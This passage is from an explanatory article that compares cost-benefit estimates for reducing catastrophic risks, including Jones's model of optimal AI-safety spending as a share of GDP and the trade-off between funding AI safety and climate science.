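| Pandemic preparedness, at the rate of President Biden's $88.2 billion request for five years | $176 billion |
| A national network to detect new pathogens in water and wastewater | $122 billion |
| Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
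| Reducing nuclear risk | Up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | Up to $10 billion |

About 94 percent of this money is for biological risks, although Ord's probability for AI is more than three times his probability for engineered pandemics. The biological share is larger because a national detection network costs far more than research grants. AI would get about $1 billion a year, which is ten times the broad federal count but less than a quarter of what climate science receives. Even people who rate AI as the greatest danger may therefore favor a budget that gives it much less money than climate.

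The calculation also tests the package as a whole, so a package could pass because of one excellent program even if another is useless. Shulman and Thornley themselves explain why the benefits of each program can't simply be added together. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10 percent chance that an escape ends in disaster, for an overall risk of 1 percent. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk. Once one is in place, adding the other removes only 0.25 points, so further spending on biodefense achieves less when earlier spending has worked.

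### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, reached much higher amounts for AI alone. Jones started from the pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) to limit a disease with a death rate of around 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk of death from AI is at least that high. If the government values a life at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

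The formal model has one representative person who receives income *y* and divides it between consumption *c* and mitigation *x*. Mitigation lowers the probability of extinction, δ(*x*), at the end of a period of about ten years. The person chooses *x* to maximize

*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) β*V*,

where *u* is the satisfaction from consumption, *V* is the value of life after the period, and β discounts the future. At the best choice, a dollar of consumption given up costs as much as the added chance of survival is worth. Jones rearranges this condition into

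*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = elasticity × risk × value of remaining life,

where *s* is the share of income spent on mitigation and the value of remaining life is a multiple of yearly consumption. Remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption ($10 million ÷ $56,000). With an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

The full model replaces the fixed elasticity with a curve, δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*x*), where δ₀ is the risk without any mitigation, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how quickly the risk falls as spending, *x*, rises. With the baseline values, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The table shows the best share of GDP when one value changes.

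| Assumption | Baseline | Lower value | Higher value | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without mitigation | 1% | 8.3% of GDP at 0.5% | 23.2% at 2% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove | 50% | 5.9% at 20% | 20.8% at 80% | 0 to 100% |
| Share of that removable risk eliminated by spending one year's GDP | 50% | 7.2% at 20% | 12.5% at 80% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | 8.3% at $5 million | 20.2% at $15 million | $5 million to $15 million |
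| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 16.9% at 5 | 10.2% at 20 | 5 to 20 |

In the third row, the best amount falls when mitigation works badly, because the money achieves little, and also when it works very well, because less money is enough. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. Counting as many future people as are alive today, and valuing each of their lives at twice an average American's remaining years, raises the best amount to 29.5 percent.

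Jones then ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations, but zero in 33 percent. When Jones let the initial risk range up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the best amount was zero in only 13 percent of the simulations.

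In the model, spending nothing is best when even the first dollar would reduce risk too little to be worth spending. With the other baseline values unchanged, this happens if spending a whole year's GDP on mitigation would remove less than about 15 percent of the removable risk, or if the initial risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. The best level of spending therefore varies from nothing to several percent of GDP across a fairly small range of assumptions, and there is little evidence about which of those assumptions are right.

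One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. That is over 3,000 times the broad federal count for AI safety and about 1.5 times the whole federal R&D budget. Jones's estimate isn't a sensible target for research grants because it covers anything that lowers the risk, including output lost by developing AI more slowly, just as the pandemic's 4 percent was mostly lost economic activity. In the interview, Jones suggested a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research, and international agreements like those on nuclear weapons. Shulman and Thornley's package also includes treaties, protective equipment and monitoring. None of these estimates includes a separate amount for research.

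### Contested probabilities

All three calculations depend on the probability of events that have never happened. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Knowing the technology doesn't make those researchers good forecasters of its effect on the world. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that in an earlier survey of machine learning researchers, slight changes in wording produced implausibly different answers.

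Advocates of spending more on catastrophic risks reply that their risk estimates don't need to be accurate, only above some fairly low value. This argument works well for Posner's asteroid example, where the estimate could be a thousand times too high without changing the conclusion. It works less well for Jones's estimate, because cutting the assumed risk by a factor of ten reduces the spending it justifies from 15.8 percent of GDP to zero.

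A better reply for pandemics does not depend on the disputed forecasts. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have struck about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of another from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year (0.002 × $16 trillion). Shulman and Thornley expect their pandemic measures to cost less than that. This argument supports broad pandemic preparedness even if no one ever engineers a pathogen, but it cannot be extended to AI safety because there has been no comparable AI disaster on which to base an estimate.

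### Unproven effectiveness

A reader of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an online post whose title claims a shortfall of more than a thousandfold, asked how much risk reduction Jones assumed a dollar buys. Jones models this, but the baseline figure, that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, is an assumption not based on any experiment. The same reader argued that some safety work may have made matters worse, as people in the field often say of each other's work. Jones's simulations exclude this possibility because their range for effectiveness starts at zero.

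The uncertainty doesn't by itself justify spending nothing. A government has to choose one amount without knowing which simulation is closest to the truth. The first dollar of mitigation is worth several dollars on average across Jones's ranges, so the best choice is to spend something, even though the best amount is zero in a third of the simulations. Allowing for work that backfires would lower that average, perhaps by a lot, and would make the choice of projects more important than the size of the budget.

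The government can also find out cheaply whether more spending would help. If it tripled its AI safety spending and the new projects produced little, it would have wasted about $200 million a year, or 0.1 percent of federal R&D. If they produced better tests or better ways to control AI systems, it would have a reason to spend more. A moderate increase is therefore much easier to justify than spending 1 percent of GDP, and the argument for it doesn't depend on Jones's numbers.

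### The case that climate is underfunded too

Parson's corrected figures suggested that climate spending was about right or as much as ten times too low, although comparisons with AI can make it seem too high. Parson also criticized official climate assessments for concentrating on middle estimates and neglecting even the top quarter of the projected range of warming, although less likely outcomes may matter more for decisions. Shulman and Thornley add that severe climate change could make other catastrophes more likely by worsening conflicts between countries. They argue that some measures, such as replacing fossil fuels, cost too much for any one country but would be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

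However, most of this concerns emissions. The world could be doing far too little to cut emissions even if another dollar of climate science would add only slightly to what governments already know. The grant studies suggest that the value of another dollar also varies within climate research, since very little of the money has gone to social research on how to reduce emissions. Moving money to that social research from better-funded climate subjects might do at least as much good as moving it from climate to AI.

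Congress could avoid choosing between the two fields by increasing total research spending. Raising spending on AI safety research to a tenth of spending on climate science would cost about $320 million more a year, or 0.16 percent of federal R&D. If all of that came from climate science, the climate science budget would shrink by nearly 8 percent. Congress could instead take it from the other 98 percent of federal research, more than half of which is for defense. But because NIST and NOAA share an appropriations bill, an increase for AI testing is more likely to compete with climate research than with weapons development.
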